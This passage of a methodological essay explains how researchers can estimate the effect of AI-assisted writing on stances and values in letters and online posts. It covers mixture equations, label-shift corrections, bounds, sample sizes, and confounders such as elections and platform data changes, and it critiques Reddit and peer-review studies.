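An AI judge can match this level. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.6 between people and its judge, after repeated changes to the judge's definitions of the values. But similar agreement on single texts doesn't guarantee correct totals. Yeste and Rosso's main classifier found 39 percent too few mentions of values at its default threshold and 28 percent too many at the threshold that gave the best F1 score. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the small language models they tried, reversed the experts' finding on one comparison by identifying the value of excitement and novelty more often in news than in manifestos.

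Correcting the classifier's counts with hand-labeled samples helped here too. The uncorrected counts detected 49 percent of the differences between languages that were significant in the experts' labels. Correcting the counts separately for each language, with about 58 annotated documents per language, raised this to 86 percent. With about 22 documents per language the correction helped less, and with about 6 it made the results worse.

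Part of the improvement may come from differences between the annotators rather than between the texts. A different team annotated each language, and the share of sentences labeled as expressing any value ranged from 30 percent in French and English to 86 percent in Hebrew. If one team labeled the human-looking letters and another labeled the AI-looking ones, the corrected result would include the difference between the teams. The same annotators should therefore label both kinds of letter.

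Human readers do see some changes in values after AI rewriting. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha in which language models rewrote constructive comments from homophobic and Islamophobic discussion threads. Annotators found that the rewrites emphasized conservative values less and emphasized more what Schwartz calls benevolence (concern for people close to us) and universalism (concern for everyone). Because people assigned these labels, classifier errors can't explain the change.

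## Extending the estimator from words to stances

Once researchers have corrected the labels, they know how many published letters are for the toll, neutral or against it, but not how many of each there would have been without AI. They might be able to estimate this by adapting the mixture model that Liang and colleagues used for words, because the stances in the published letters are also a mixture of those in human and AI-modified text.

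### The stance mixture equation

The underlying stance distribution, h, gives the shares of letters for, neutral and against that the newspaper would have printed if nobody had used AI. The observed distribution, m, gives the shares it did print. If a share α of the letters are AI-modified, and the transition matrix T gives the probability that AI revision turns each stance into each of the others, then

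m = (1 − α)h + αTh.

Th is the stance distribution that would result if AI revised every letter. Suppose h is 50 percent for, 20 percent neutral and 30 percent against, and T is as follows.

| Stance before revision | For afterwards | Neutral afterwards | Against afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Neutral | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Against | 10% | 30% | 60% |

If a chatbot revised 100 letters with this mix of stances, 9 of the 50 supporting letters and 9 of the 30 opposing ones would become neutral, while 3 of the 20 neutral letters would take a side. The revised letters would be 45 percent for, 35 percent neutral and 20 percent against. If only 20 percent of all letters were AI-modified, the letters the newspaper prints would be 49 percent for, 23 percent neutral and 28 percent against.

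Now let h₀ be the stance distribution before ChatGPT, when the published and underlying distributions were the same. The change since then is

m − h₀ = (h − h₀) + α(Th − h).

The term h − h₀ is the change in what people would have written unaided, whatever caused it, and α(Th − h) is the effect of AI revision. In the example, AI revision lowers support by 1 point and opposition by 2, and raises the neutral share by 3. These effects are small compared with the entries in T because most letters never went through a chatbot. At α = 20 percent, a model that turns 30 percent of the objections it revises neutral changes only 6 percent of all objections in this way.

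### Why stance labels alone cannot identify α

The shares of K stances add up to 100 percent, so the published letters provide K − 1 independent equations. Even if researchers know T exactly, they have K unknowns, which are α and the K − 1 independent shares in h. Finer labels don't help, since five labels, for example, give four equations and five unknowns.

Each row of the next table would produce exactly the same published letters (49 percent for, 23 percent neutral and 28 percent against).

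| AI-modified share | Underlying for / neutral / against |
|---|---|
| 0% | 49.0 / 23.0 / 28.0 |
| 20% | 50.0 / 20.0 / 30.0 |
| 40% | 51.1 / 16.4 / 32.5 |
| 60% | 52.4 / 12.0 / 35.5 |

In fact, every α from 0 to 98 percent fits the published letters with some choice of h.

An analyst could get a single answer by assuming that h hasn't changed since before ChatGPT. The neutral share is then 20 + 15α, so a published share of 23 percent implies that α is 20 percent. But suppose one percentage point of letters really moved from "for" to "neutral", which makes h 49, 21 and 30 percent. With α still at 20 percent, the newspaper would print 48.1, 23.9 and 28.0 percent. The analyst would divide the 3.9-point rise in the neutral share by 15 and conclude that α is 26 percent.

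The other labels would give different estimates (39 percent from the fall in support and 20 percent from the fall in opposition), so the analyst could tell that h had changed or that T was wrong. But if 1 percent of letters really moved from "for" to "neutral" and 2 percent from "against" to "neutral", the published letters would match an α of 20 percent perfectly even if nobody had used AI, and the analyst could not detect the error from the labels.

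*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that developers build into a model's output. One type of watermark makes the model favor a secret list of "green" words. Suppose half the words in human text are green, and 55 percent of the words in an essay are. The essay could be 20 percent AI text in which 75 percent of the words are green, or 50 percent AI text in which 60 percent are. Nobody can tell which without knowing how strongly the model favors green words.

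Software can still produce a number. Li and colleagues analyze a common technique that forces a single answer by adding a tiny penalty for large values. In this example, their formula gives an AI share of 32 percent whether the true share is 20 or 50 percent, and a longer essay wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. An α estimated from stance labels alone would be just as arbitrary.

### Solving for the underlying stances

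Researchers can fix this by estimating α from word frequencies and T from paired revisions. That leaves only h unknown, and there are enough equations to solve for it.

Let x be the underlying share of supporting letters. The 80 percent of letters written without AI keep their stance, and AI revision preserves 80 percent of the supporting letters among the rest, so 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 96 percent of supporting letters stay supportive. Revision also turns 0.2 × 10 = 2 percent of all other letters into supporting ones. The published share of 49 percent therefore gives

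0.49 = 0.96x + 0.02(1 − x),

so x = 0.47 / 0.94, or 50 percent. The equations for the other two stances give 20 and 30 percent. If one point of letters had really moved from "for" to "neutral", the same calculation would recover that change too.

The result is not very sensitive to errors in α. If α for the toll letters were as uncertain as it was for the EMNLP peer reviews (11.7 to 25.5 percent), the underlying neutral share would be between 19.1 and 21.3 percent, and AI revision would account for 1.7 to 3.9 points of the published 23 percent.

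Errors in T also shrink in the final estimate, because they affect only the AI-modified letters. If researchers use just 30 pairs of opposing letters to estimate that 30 percent of opposing letters become neutral, the margin of error is 16 points. But if 30 percent of all letters are opposing and 20 percent of those are AI-modified, that error moves the estimated neutral share by only about 1 point.

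However, α and T have to refer to the same unit of text and the same degree of AI revision. In the stance equation, α is the share of letters written with AI, not the share of sentences. If 30 percent of letters are half AI-written, the sentence-level estimate is 15 percent, and an analyst who used it would correct for only half of the AI effect. If α counts only heavily revised letters, T should also be estimated from heavy revisions.

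### Established methods for estimating class shares

This calculation generalizes the earlier correction for detector errors. With more than two classes, a confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity. This table shows how often a classifier gives each label to members of each class.

In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe this kind of correction as the standard way to estimate class shares. For the toll letters, the underlying stance corresponds to the true class, and the published stance corresponds to the classifier's label. The confusion matrix becomes a weighted average of T, with weight α, and a table in which no stance changes, with weight 1 − α.

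*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that the estimated shares approach the true ones as the samples grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate. It traces the method to a 1966 epidemiology paper. The proof requires that the training data include every class and that the confusion matrix be invertible, meaning that different class shares always produce different shares of predicted labels. If a classifier can't distinguish two classes at all, their shares can't be recovered. If it can barely distinguish them, solving the equations can turn slight errors in the matrix into large errors in the estimated shares, as *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) cautions.

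This is less of a problem for the toll letters because even if a chatbot made every letter it touched neutral, the other 80 percent would be unaffected, and their stances would still determine h. The blended matrix is invertible whenever α is below 50 percent, whatever T is. At α = 20 percent, a 1-point error in the published share of opposing letters produces an error of only 1.1 points in the underlying share.

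Lipton and colleagues also assume "label shift", meaning that the share of each class can change but its members look the same as before. In their example, a winter outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how it appears on an X-ray. AI revision violates this assumption because it makes some objections look neutral. An analyst who measured a classifier's confusion matrix on letters from before ChatGPT and used it to correct counts for 2026 would leave out the effect of revision, which the stance equation includes through T.

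Saerens and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the classifier's probabilities instead of its final labels. Their method starts with the class shares in the training data and adjusts each text's probabilities as if those shares were correct for the new corpus. It then averages the adjusted probabilities to get new shares, and repeats both steps until the shares stop changing. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) treats this and the confusion-matrix method as the two main families of solutions.

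Saerens and colleagues compared their iterative method with the confusion-matrix method on artificial data, using a training set with two equally common classes. When the true share of one class in the new data was 50 percent, both methods came within 1 percentage point. When it was 10 percent, the iterative method estimated 14.7 percent and the confusion-matrix method estimated 18.1 percent. One likely reason for the larger error is that the team measured the confusion matrix on the classifier's training cases, which made the classifier look more accurate than it was.

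Hopkins and King estimate the share of texts in each category without classifying each text individually. They count how often combinations of words appear in hand-labeled texts of each category, then find the category shares that best reproduce the counts in the whole corpus. Applied to stance, their method would estimate m, so it could replace the stance labels, but it would not separate a change in h from the effect of AI.

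### What the solution assumes

The equation uses the same h for people who use AI and people who don't. Suppose instead that 40 percent of opponents, 20 percent of neutral authors and 8 percent of supporters use a chatbot. Overall, α is still 20 percent, but the newspaper now prints 50.8 percent for, 23.7 percent neutral and 25.5 percent against. Solving the equation gives an underlying opposition of 27.2 percent, but the true figure is 30 percent, so the correction restores less than half of the opposition that AI revision removed.

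Estimating α separately for different groups of authors, as Wu and Yao did for countries and fields, reduces this problem. The estimate then requires only that AI users have similar stances to other authors in the same group.

T must also match how people use AI. If authors notice and reject some of the AI's changes, T will overstate its effect. Suppose each change of stance happens only half as often in published letters as in the experiment that produced T. The true share of neutral letters is 20 percent, but the newspaper would print 21.5 percent, and an analyst who used the experiment's T would estimate 18.4 percent. The corrected figure would be slightly further off than the uncorrected one.

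Existing data fill in only parts of T. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays with AI revisions of each, which is the right structure, but the students had to argue for or against self-driving cars, so the essays can't show what happens to neutral texts. Liu and colleagues published transition matrices for nine models, but these start from assigned stances instead of human drafts, and using one of them as T would count misread letters as rewritten ones.

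Finally, AI use must be the only link between word use and stance. Suppose a marker word appears in 1 percent of human sentences in letters that take a side, 2 percent of those in neutral letters, and 5 percent of AI sentences. If the neutral share rose from 20 to 30 percent without any AI use, the word would become slightly more common, making the word-based estimate of α 2.6 percent instead of zero. The analyst would attribute a few tenths of a point of the 10-point rise to AI. Choosing marker words that are equally common in human letters of every stance would prevent this.

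### Using words and labels from the same letters

So far, α comes from the words of the whole corpus and m from its labels. Researchers can learn more by looking at which stances appear in the letters that sound like AI. Let u be the stance distribution of the unassisted letters and v that of the AI-modified ones. The probability that a letter contains words x and has stance s is then

(1 − α)uₛP(x) + αvₛQ(x).

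Summing this over all stances gives the word mixture that Liang and colleagues use, and summing it over all possible words gives the published share of stance s.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 99 percent, and 2,000 of 10,000 letters are AI-modified. It flags 1,780 letters, of which 1,700 are AI-modified and 80 are not. In the original example, 34.3 percent of the flagged letters and 20.5 percent of the others would be neutral. Since the analyst knows roughly how many AI-modified letters each group contains, the analyst can solve two equations, one for each group, to find that 35 percent of AI-modified letters and 20 percent of unassisted letters are neutral.

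If AI users and other authors have the same stances, u is the underlying distribution, so T is not needed to find h. Researchers can instead use T to check their assumptions. If v differs from what T predicts, the two groups have different stances or T is wrong.

If researchers trust T, they can also drop the assumption that both groups have the same stances. In the example where opponents use chatbots most, the AI-modified letters are 24 percent for, 38.6 percent neutral and 37.4 percent against. Researchers can work backward through T to find that, without AI, these letters would have been 20 percent for, 20 percent neutral and 60 percent against. Combining that result with the unassisted letters, weighted by each group's share of all letters, gives the correct total of 50, 20 and 30 percent.

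But working backward requires T to be invertible, because the calculation no longer uses the unassisted letters to infer what the AI users would have written. If a chatbot made mild and strong opposition as hard to tell apart as the polished messages in Chen and Chen's hostility test, nobody could recover the original mix from the polished letters. Even with the T in the example, a 1-point error in the share of AI-modified letters that express opposition becomes an error of about 1.8 points in the estimate of their writers' original opposition.

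No published study seems to have fitted a joint model of this kind, though the word mixture, transition matrices for stance and methods for recovering class shares have each been published separately. Tsirtsis and colleagues come close in theory, with a function that turns each underlying opinion into the one readers see, but they don't estimate AI use from a corpus. *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge* (2026) estimates AI use for individual documents from their words but has no term for stance. The stance equation and the joint formula follow from those published parts by simple algebra, but still need testing on mixtures of letters whose stances and AI use are known.

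### Bounds when the assumptions fail

Even without knowing T, researchers can put an upper bound on how much AI revision changed the published stances. If AI modified 20 percent of letters, revision can't have moved the share of any stance by more than 20 percentage points, because AI didn't change the other 80 percent.

*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) derives bounds of this kind for any data in which a limited share of the observations may be wrong. It also shows that the bounds are narrower if the errors are unrelated to the true values, which for the toll letters would mean that AI use is unrelated to the author's stance.

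| Stance | Published share | Possible underlying share | If AI use is unrelated to stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 49% | 29–69% | 36–61% |
| Neutral | 23% | 3–43% | 4–29% |
| Against | 28% | 8–48% | 10–35% |

For example, suppose that 23 of 100 published letters are neutral and that AI modified 20 of the 100. If all 20 took a side before AI modified them and are neutral now, 3 letters would have been neutral without AI. If all 20 were neutral before and take a side now, 43 letters would have been neutral without AI.

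If AI use is unrelated to stance, the 80 unassisted letters have the same mix of stances as the underlying corpus. Between 3 and 23 of them are neutral, so the underlying neutral share is between about 4 and 29 percent. *Identification of Expected Outcomes in a Data Error Mixing Model* examines a weaker assumption, that the averages of two groups may differ by a constant factor. An analyst could similarly assume that AI users are at most twice as likely as other authors to oppose the toll.

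These ranges are too wide to be useful for most questions about public opinion, but even limited knowledge of T narrows them a lot. Suppose experiments show that AI revision never makes more than 30 percent of the letters on any side neutral, and never makes more than 15 percent of neutral letters take a side. Revision would then have added at most 0.2 × 30 = 6 points to the neutral share and removed at most 0.2 × 15 = 3, so the underlying share would be between 17 and 26 percent, regardless of which authors used AI.

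The bounds are most informative when opinion changes a lot. If opposition fell by 30 points and 20 percent of letters were AI-modified, at least 10 points of the fall must have another cause. At the same 20 percent share, a fall of less than 20 points could be entirely due to AI revision or have nothing to do with it.

The calculation needs an upper limit on α, but an excess vocabulary estimate gives a lower limit. The mixture estimate can also be too low, because it barely detects proofreading. When Chen and Chen asked models only to correct grammar, the models still changed 3 to 6 percent of the text. The bound holds only if α includes every letter that a model changed, however slightly.

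### Expressed values

The same equation works for expressed values with one adjustment. A letter can express several values, so researchers have to treat each value separately and label it as present or absent.

Suppose 30 percent of letters would appeal to personal freedom without AI. If AI revision removes that appeal from 40 percent of the letters that contain it and adds it to 5 percent of the others, 21.5 percent of revised letters contain it. If 20 percent of published letters are revised with AI (α = 20 percent), 28.3 percent of all published letters contain the appeal, 1.7 points lower than without AI. With only two labels, there is one equation for two unknowns, so researchers still need to estimate α from words.

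### How many texts the estimate needs

To detect a rise in the neutral share from 20 to 23 percent, researchers need about 2,900 letters from before ChatGPT and another 2,900 from afterwards. With samples of this size, they have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 percent level. The number for each period comes from the standard formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

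where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, here 0.20 and 0.23. It assumes that the letters are independent and the labels are correct.

If α were 2 percent, the same T would raise the neutral share by only 0.3 points. Detecting that would take about 280,000 letters per period, nearly 100 times as many as when α is 20 percent. Few collections of opinion writing are that large, although some archives of social media posts are.

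Collecting more letters won't remove a systematic error in α. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, errors in α of about 2 points were common. An error of that size changes the estimated AI effect by 0.3 points, as much as the entire effect when α is 2 percent.

Comparing AI-modified and unassisted letters from the same period takes far fewer texts, because the neutral shares of the two groups differ by 15 points. With a perfect detector, about 500 letters would be enough at α = 20 percent and about 4,000 at α = 2 percent. Real detectors make errors, so more letters would be needed, especially when AI use is rare. Without a reliable T, this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the essay experiment on money and happiness.

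## Events, platform changes and changes in who writes

In the stance equation, h − h₀ stands for every change in published stances that would have happened without AI. Many such changes have happened since late 2022. Elections and wars shifted opinion, and X and Reddit restricted researchers' access to data. AI also leads some people to write who otherwise would not have, and the equation leaves them out. Each of these changes can be mistaken for an effect of AI revision or hide one.

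### Elections, wars and topics

The United States held midterm elections on November 8, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 22 days later. People probably argue about politics most fiercely during a campaign, so a study that compared autumn 2022 with the following winter could find that political writing had calmed down and wrongly attribute the change to chatbots. A study that ran from spring 2024 to that November's presidential election would have the opposite bias. Daily data would help, because an election should cause a change around polling day, while AI use grows over months. Data from the 2018 midterms would show how much calmer people usually become after a vote.

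A war can move opinion in either direction, and it also changes what people write about. Suppose half of a newspaper's letters are about a road toll and half are about a war, and that 20 percent of the toll letters and 40 percent of the war letters are neutral. Overall, 30 percent of letters are neutral. If letters about the war grow to three-quarters of the total, the neutral share rises to 35 percent, even though nobody has changed position. A shift in topics always biases the overall figures toward stances that are more common on the growing topic than on the shrinking one. Analysts can remove this bias by measuring the change within each topic and holding the mix of topics constant.

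### Data access, moderation and ranking

In early 2023, X and Reddit announced that they would end free access to their data. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) reports that anyone could previously download up to two million recent tweets a month for free, and research institutions could use the whole archive. X's new basic tier offered 15,000 tweets a month for $200. Many researchers needed another source of data for later months, and switching sources can create a false trend.

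In *Navigating the Post-API Dilemma*, Poudel and Weninger (2024) tested Google search results as a substitute for Reddit data. They searched for 1,000 keywords and compared the results with a nearly complete archive of Reddit from January 2023. The posts that Google returned had a median score (upvotes minus downvotes) of 21, compared with 1 in the archive. They were also more positive, less political and less vulgar. A study that switched from the archive to Google would therefore find that Reddit had become more polite, which could be mistaken for the influence of chatbots. Researchers can measure this false change by collecting the same month from both sources, as Poudel and Weninger did.

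A sample of popular posts can also misrepresent the share of AI text. La Cava and colleagues compared the scores of AI-flagged and human comments in 102 combinations of subreddit and month. The difference was significant in 26, and AI-flagged comments scored higher in 25 of those. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) found the opposite on the blogging site Medium, where AI-flagged articles averaged 69 likes and the rest averaged 128.

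Collecting posts long after they were written causes a different bias. X removes the posts of closed and banned accounts from its public data. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) points out that a researcher studying online abuse may therefore end up studying how well the platform deletes it. Older months have had more time to lose abusive posts, so hostility could seem to have risen in data downloaded today, which would hide any softening by AI. Comparing an old download with a new one of the same month would reveal the loss. Archives that copy posts soon after they are written have less of this problem, but even the main Reddit archive lacks anything deleted before it was copied, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021).

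Moderation changes can bias a trend in either direction. Twitter, now X, changed owners in October 2022 and soon reinstated many banned accounts, which probably made the site more hostile just as people were starting to use ChatGPT. A wave of bans would have the opposite effect. Researchers who know which accounts returned or disappeared can recalculate the trend without them. Changes in how a platform ranks posts are harder to correct for, because ranking affects which posts people see and answer. A random sample of all posts avoids favoring those the platform promoted, but only the platform's records could show how ranking changed people's replies.

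Reddit's new fees also affected who was writing. Almost 7,000 subreddits went private in protest on June 12, 2023, which disrupted an experiment described in *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025). On July 1, popular third-party apps for reading Reddit shut down. In *Reddit Rehab*, Waltenberger, Voggenreiter and colleagues (2025) followed 9,125 users of these apps and found that 22 percent left the site for good. If those people had distinctive opinions, their departure would shift the mix of opinions in the forums they left, and researchers could use their old comments to tell in which direction. But the app shutdowns had no visible effect on the total number of comments in the ten forums that these users liked most, including r/politics, so the bias there is probably small.

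### Writing tools and new writers

Platforms also add and withdraw AI writing tools. On the question-and-answer site Quora, the share of AI-flagged text reached 39 percent in August 2023 and fell to about 20 percent by autumn 2024. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* suggests that Quora's launch of its chatbot platform Poe caused the rise and users' disappointment with it caused the fall, but tests neither idea. A stance shift caused by a built-in tool is a real AI effect, but it may be larger or smaller than the effect of AI in general because each tool has its own default instructions. The platform's usage logs would show which texts came from the tool.

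AI can also change the balance of published opinion by making it easier to write. Suppose a newspaper prints 1,000 letters about the toll, 400 for, 200 neutral and 400 against. Chatbots then help 200 busy commuters write their first letters, of which 40 are for, 20 neutral and 140 against. Opposition rises from 40 to 45 percent (540 of 1,200 letters), although no chatbot has changed anyone's position. The stance equation can't represent this because it assumes that every printed letter would also have existed without AI. If chatbots also softened some existing objections, the new opposing letters could completely hide that effect.

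Author names or account histories would solve much of this problem. Researchers could measure the change among people who wrote in both periods, then add the effect of people who joined or left.

There is little evidence on how many people have started writing because of AI. On Medium, authors with 1,000 followers or fewer had the highest average share of AI-flagged articles, at 54 percent. This is consistent with newcomers relying on AI, but the sample included only authors with at least one flagged article, and an author with few followers may have been writing for years. On Reddit, about 2 percent of active users wrote all the comments that La Cava and colleagues flagged. The personal opinions of so few people could easily make AI-flagged text lean one way, whatever the model's own influence.

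### Political comments on Reddit

The most direct attempt to measure ChatGPT's effect on political writing is *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, by Gavin Wang and colleagues. They studied 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. The texts come from September 2022 through February 2023 and the same months a year earlier, so they predate Reddit's restrictions on access to its data.

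Wang and colleagues calculated how much the comments changed after November 30, 2022, then subtracted the change after November 30, 2021. This method, difference-in-differences, removes seasonal patterns that are the same every year. They also compared each person's comments only with that person's earlier ones. To keep newcomers from affecting the result, they included only people who had commented between June 1 and December 1, 2021.

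Wang and colleagues measured political slant by counting phrases. In the 2021 record of speeches in Congress, Democrats were more likely to say "gun violence" and Republicans "gas prices". A comment is scored from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), depending on which of these phrases it contains. They labeled an author liberal-leaning if the author's average score from June to December 2021 was below zero, and conservative-leaning if it was above zero.

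After ChatGPT's release, the slant of liberal-leaning authors shifted by −0.0030 relative to the year before, and that of conservative-leaning authors by +0.0026. Wang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT made the forum more polarized. The shift is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but they describe it as large enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30 percent on its side. This is possible because at least half of all comments score zero, so even a tiny score counts as fairly extreme.

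The phrase count is a poor measure of stance. A comment that mocks Republicans for complaining about gas prices gets a conservative score. The scores' correlation with those of seven machine-learning classifiers was never above about 0.03. The scores also respond to the news. They moved right for about a week in December 2022, when a House committee recommended prosecuting Donald Trump, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to people discussing the story. Some phrases, such as "low vaccination rates" and "covid relief bill", were more topical in the first winter than in the second.

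### The effect comes from the comparison year

Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the year before ChatGPT. Comments by liberal-leaning authors became more conservative by 0.0029 after November 30, 2021, but moved by only −0.0001 after November 30, 2022. The corresponding changes for conservative-leaning authors were −0.0029 and −0.0003. Neither group became noticeably more partisan after ChatGPT's release, but both had moved toward the center the previous winter and did not do so again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they found a departure from the previous year's pattern, not an absolute divergence.

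The way they labeled authors probably explains the earlier movement. Someone who rarely comments might happen to write "gun violence" in October 2021. The study would then label them liberal-leaning throughout, and the same comment would give them a liberal score for that autumn. When they wrote about other things in the winter, their score would return to about zero, an effect called regression to the mean. This would not happen in 2022–23, because all of those comments came after the labeling period. Zeldow and Hatfield (2021), in *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*, caution that matching groups on their earlier outcomes can create bias in the same way.

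Wang and colleagues also ran the analysis with three false release dates, to rule out the midterms and a general trend toward polarization as explanations. The table shows the results for liberal-leaning authors. Negative numbers mean a more liberal slant.

| Date tested | Change a year earlier | Change at the tested date | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2022 (ChatGPT) | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
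| November 8, 2022 (midterms) | +0.0009 | 0.0000 | −0.0009 |
| May 30, 2022 | −0.0033 | +0.0003 | +0.0036 |
| November 30, 2021 | −0.0003 | +0.0030 | +0.0033 |

A false date should give an effect close to zero. The midterm date's effect is fairly close to zero, so the election probably does not explain the main result. But the other two false dates give effects at least as large as ChatGPT's, in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues argue that this rules out a general trend toward polarization.

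Regression to the mean explains the whole table. Authors' comments seem to become more liberal around June 1, 2021, when the labeling period begins, and less liberal around December 1, 2021, when it ends. The changes are small away from those two dates, so the polarization result most likely comes from the labels. Labeling authors by comments from before September 2021 would remove the overlap and test this directly.

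### Less active authors and the echo effect

Wang and colleagues' main evidence that AI caused the polarization is that it was concentrated among less active authors, those below the 90th percentile in number of comments. Among liberal-leaning authors, the effect was −0.0082 for the less active and −0.0022 for the rest. Relative to the previous year, the less active authors' comments also became three words longer, and an AI detector rated them slightly less likely to be human-written.

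But regression to the mean is also strongest among people who write little, because a single phrase shifts their average more. The signs of AI use also come mostly from the comparison year. After ChatGPT's release, less active liberal-leaning authors wrote comments that were 0.2 words shorter than before, and the detector rated those comments slightly more human.

The detector is also unreliable. OpenAI released it in 2019 to recognize text from GPT-2, a much older model, and its F1 score was only 0.484 on the benchmark in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*. It gave comments in Wang and colleagues' data an average probability of 29 percent of being human-written, even though nine of the twelve months studied came before ChatGPT's release.

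Wang and colleagues used the same detector to look for a mechanism. They labeled as "LLM-assisted" the 30 percent of comments that the detector rated least likely to be human-written. This definition would label 30 percent of comments as AI-assisted even if nobody used AI. After ChatGPT's release, these comments moved further than others toward the slant of the posts they answered, which strengthened views in replies to people on the same side and moderated them in replies to opponents. Wang and colleagues suggest that chatbots tend to produce text that agrees with whatever text they receive, and that the strengthening effect is larger than the moderating one.

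That is plausible, but the comments labeled LLM-assisted are also longer, and a longer reply is more likely to repeat a phrase from the original post, whether to agree with it or attack it. If comments with equally low scores echoed posts just as much in 2021, AI would not be the cause.

### How much rewriting could explain

ChatGPT's release date is also a poor measure of how many people were using it. Askitas (2025) notes in *The Behavioral Signature of GenAI in Scientific Communication* that the release was an outside shock, but each author chose whether to adopt the tool. On Reddit as a whole, the AI-flagged share rose from about 1.3 percent before ChatGPT to 2.9 percent in February 2023. In r/politics, La Cava and colleagues never found more than 1.28 percent, although a slightly looser threshold doubles their estimates.

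Such a small share limits how far direct rewriting could move the overall slant. If AI modified 1.6 percent of comments, it would have to shift each one by an average of 0.19, more than five standard deviations of a comment's slant, to move the overall slant by 0.0030. Even if AI modified 5 percent, the average shift would have to be 0.06, or 1.7 standard deviations. This limit does not cover indirect influence, since people who read AI comments might also change how they write. But that influence should build up gradually, whereas Wang and colleagues find that polarization appeared immediately after the release.

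### The fall in hostility

Wang and colleagues also found that comments became more civil, and this change did come after ChatGPT's release. Hostility, which they measured by how similar a comment's words are to "hate", fell by about 0.004 relative to the previous year, or 0.03 standard deviations. Toxicity, the predicted share of readers who would call a comment toxic, fell by about 0.002 from an average of 0.173. This fall was significant only at the 10 percent level, but it was larger and clearer when the team averaged each author's comments by day.

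The decline in hostility was greater among active authors, who showed the fewest signs of using AI, and it also appeared in comments that the detector classified as human. Wang and colleagues suggest that polite AI comments changed the forum's norms. The end of the midterm campaign is a simpler explanation. There was no national election in 2021, so subtracting that year's change would not remove any drop in hostility that follows elections. The published false-date tests don't rule this out because they cover only slant. The winter after the 2018 midterms would be a better comparison.

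### AI-aided reviews of AI-aided papers

Comparing AI and human texts from the same period avoids many of these problems, but the texts may differ in other ways. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) asked whether peer reviewers who use AI are especially kind to papers written with AI. They applied Liang and colleagues' mixture estimator to individual papers and reviews, and counted a document as AI-aided if its estimated share of AI text was above 15 percent. The table shows average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10.

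| | Human review | AI-aided review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-aided paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-aided reviews seem to give AI-aided papers an extra 0.38 points, and adjusting for research area made almost no difference. But comparing human and AI-aided reviews of the same paper reduced the effect to 0.096 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.058).

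Most of the apparent favoritism came from differences in the papers' quality. Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper to measure its quality. AI-aided papers made up 6.2 percent of the lowest-rated group and 2.2 percent of the highest-rated. AI-aided reviews gave weak papers in general scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, and gave good papers about the same scores. AI-aided papers gained more from AI-aided reviews because more of these papers were weak.

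The team repeated the same-paper comparison within four quality bands and found no significant favoritism in any of them. This doesn't rule out favoritism, since the top band contained only 29 AI-aided papers. In a separate regression, AI-aided papers of middling quality did receive extra leniency of about 0.5 points.

An experiment with reviews written entirely by GPT-4o supports the explanation based on quality. The model gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, which helps weak papers most. Across all the sampled ICLR 2025 papers, its reviews raised the ratings of AI-aided papers by 0.63 points more than those of human-written papers. Accepted papers showed no such difference.

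The same problem could arise with letters about the toll. If chatbots soften furious letters more than mild ones, and chatbot users are angrier to begin with, researchers would need to compare letters that started out equally angry.

### Designs that help

False dates are most informative when researchers try many of them. Askitas found that the average word in economics abstracts became longer after ChatGPT's release, but found no such shift around a false date in 2018. He dates the release to March 2023, about three months late. The 2018 result makes a long-running trend a less likely explanation, but a single false date can't show how often shifts of that size occur by chance. If 3 of 40 false dates produced an effect as large as the one at the real date, the real effect would be unremarkable.

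Topics that AI revision doesn't affect can also serve as a comparison. Suppose revision experiments show that chatbots make letters about tolls milder but not letters about potholes. If both kinds of letter became milder in the same month, something other than AI revision probably caused at least part of the change.

Following the same authors over time removes the effect of newcomers, but it also leaves out people whom AI encouraged to start writing. Researchers should report results both for the same authors and for all authors. To label authors, they should use texts from outside all the periods they compare.

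Another option is to compare a platform where people use AI with one where they don't. As Zeldow and Hatfield explain, differences between the two can bias a difference-in-differences study only if the differences or their effects change over time. Suppose two towns have the same toll, and the second town's letter writers are older. This causes no bias if age always has the same effect on stance. But if both councils give pensioners a discount during the study, support will rise more in the second town. The analyst then has to let the effect of age vary over time, because a fixed adjustment would not remove the bias. Adjusting for something that AI itself changes, such as the length of letters, can create a new bias.

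All large open platforms now contain some AI text, but the amount varies. Because r/politics has a low share of AI text, it might be more useful as a comparison for forums where people use AI heavily.

Releasing a writing tool in stages provides a stronger test, especially if the platform chooses at random who gets it first. Everyone experiences the same elections and wars, but only some have the tool. With the transition matrix and stances from the earlier toll example, a 10-point rise in AI use should raise the neutral share by 1.5 points. A very different result would suggest that the matrix is wrong or that the tool attracted new writers.

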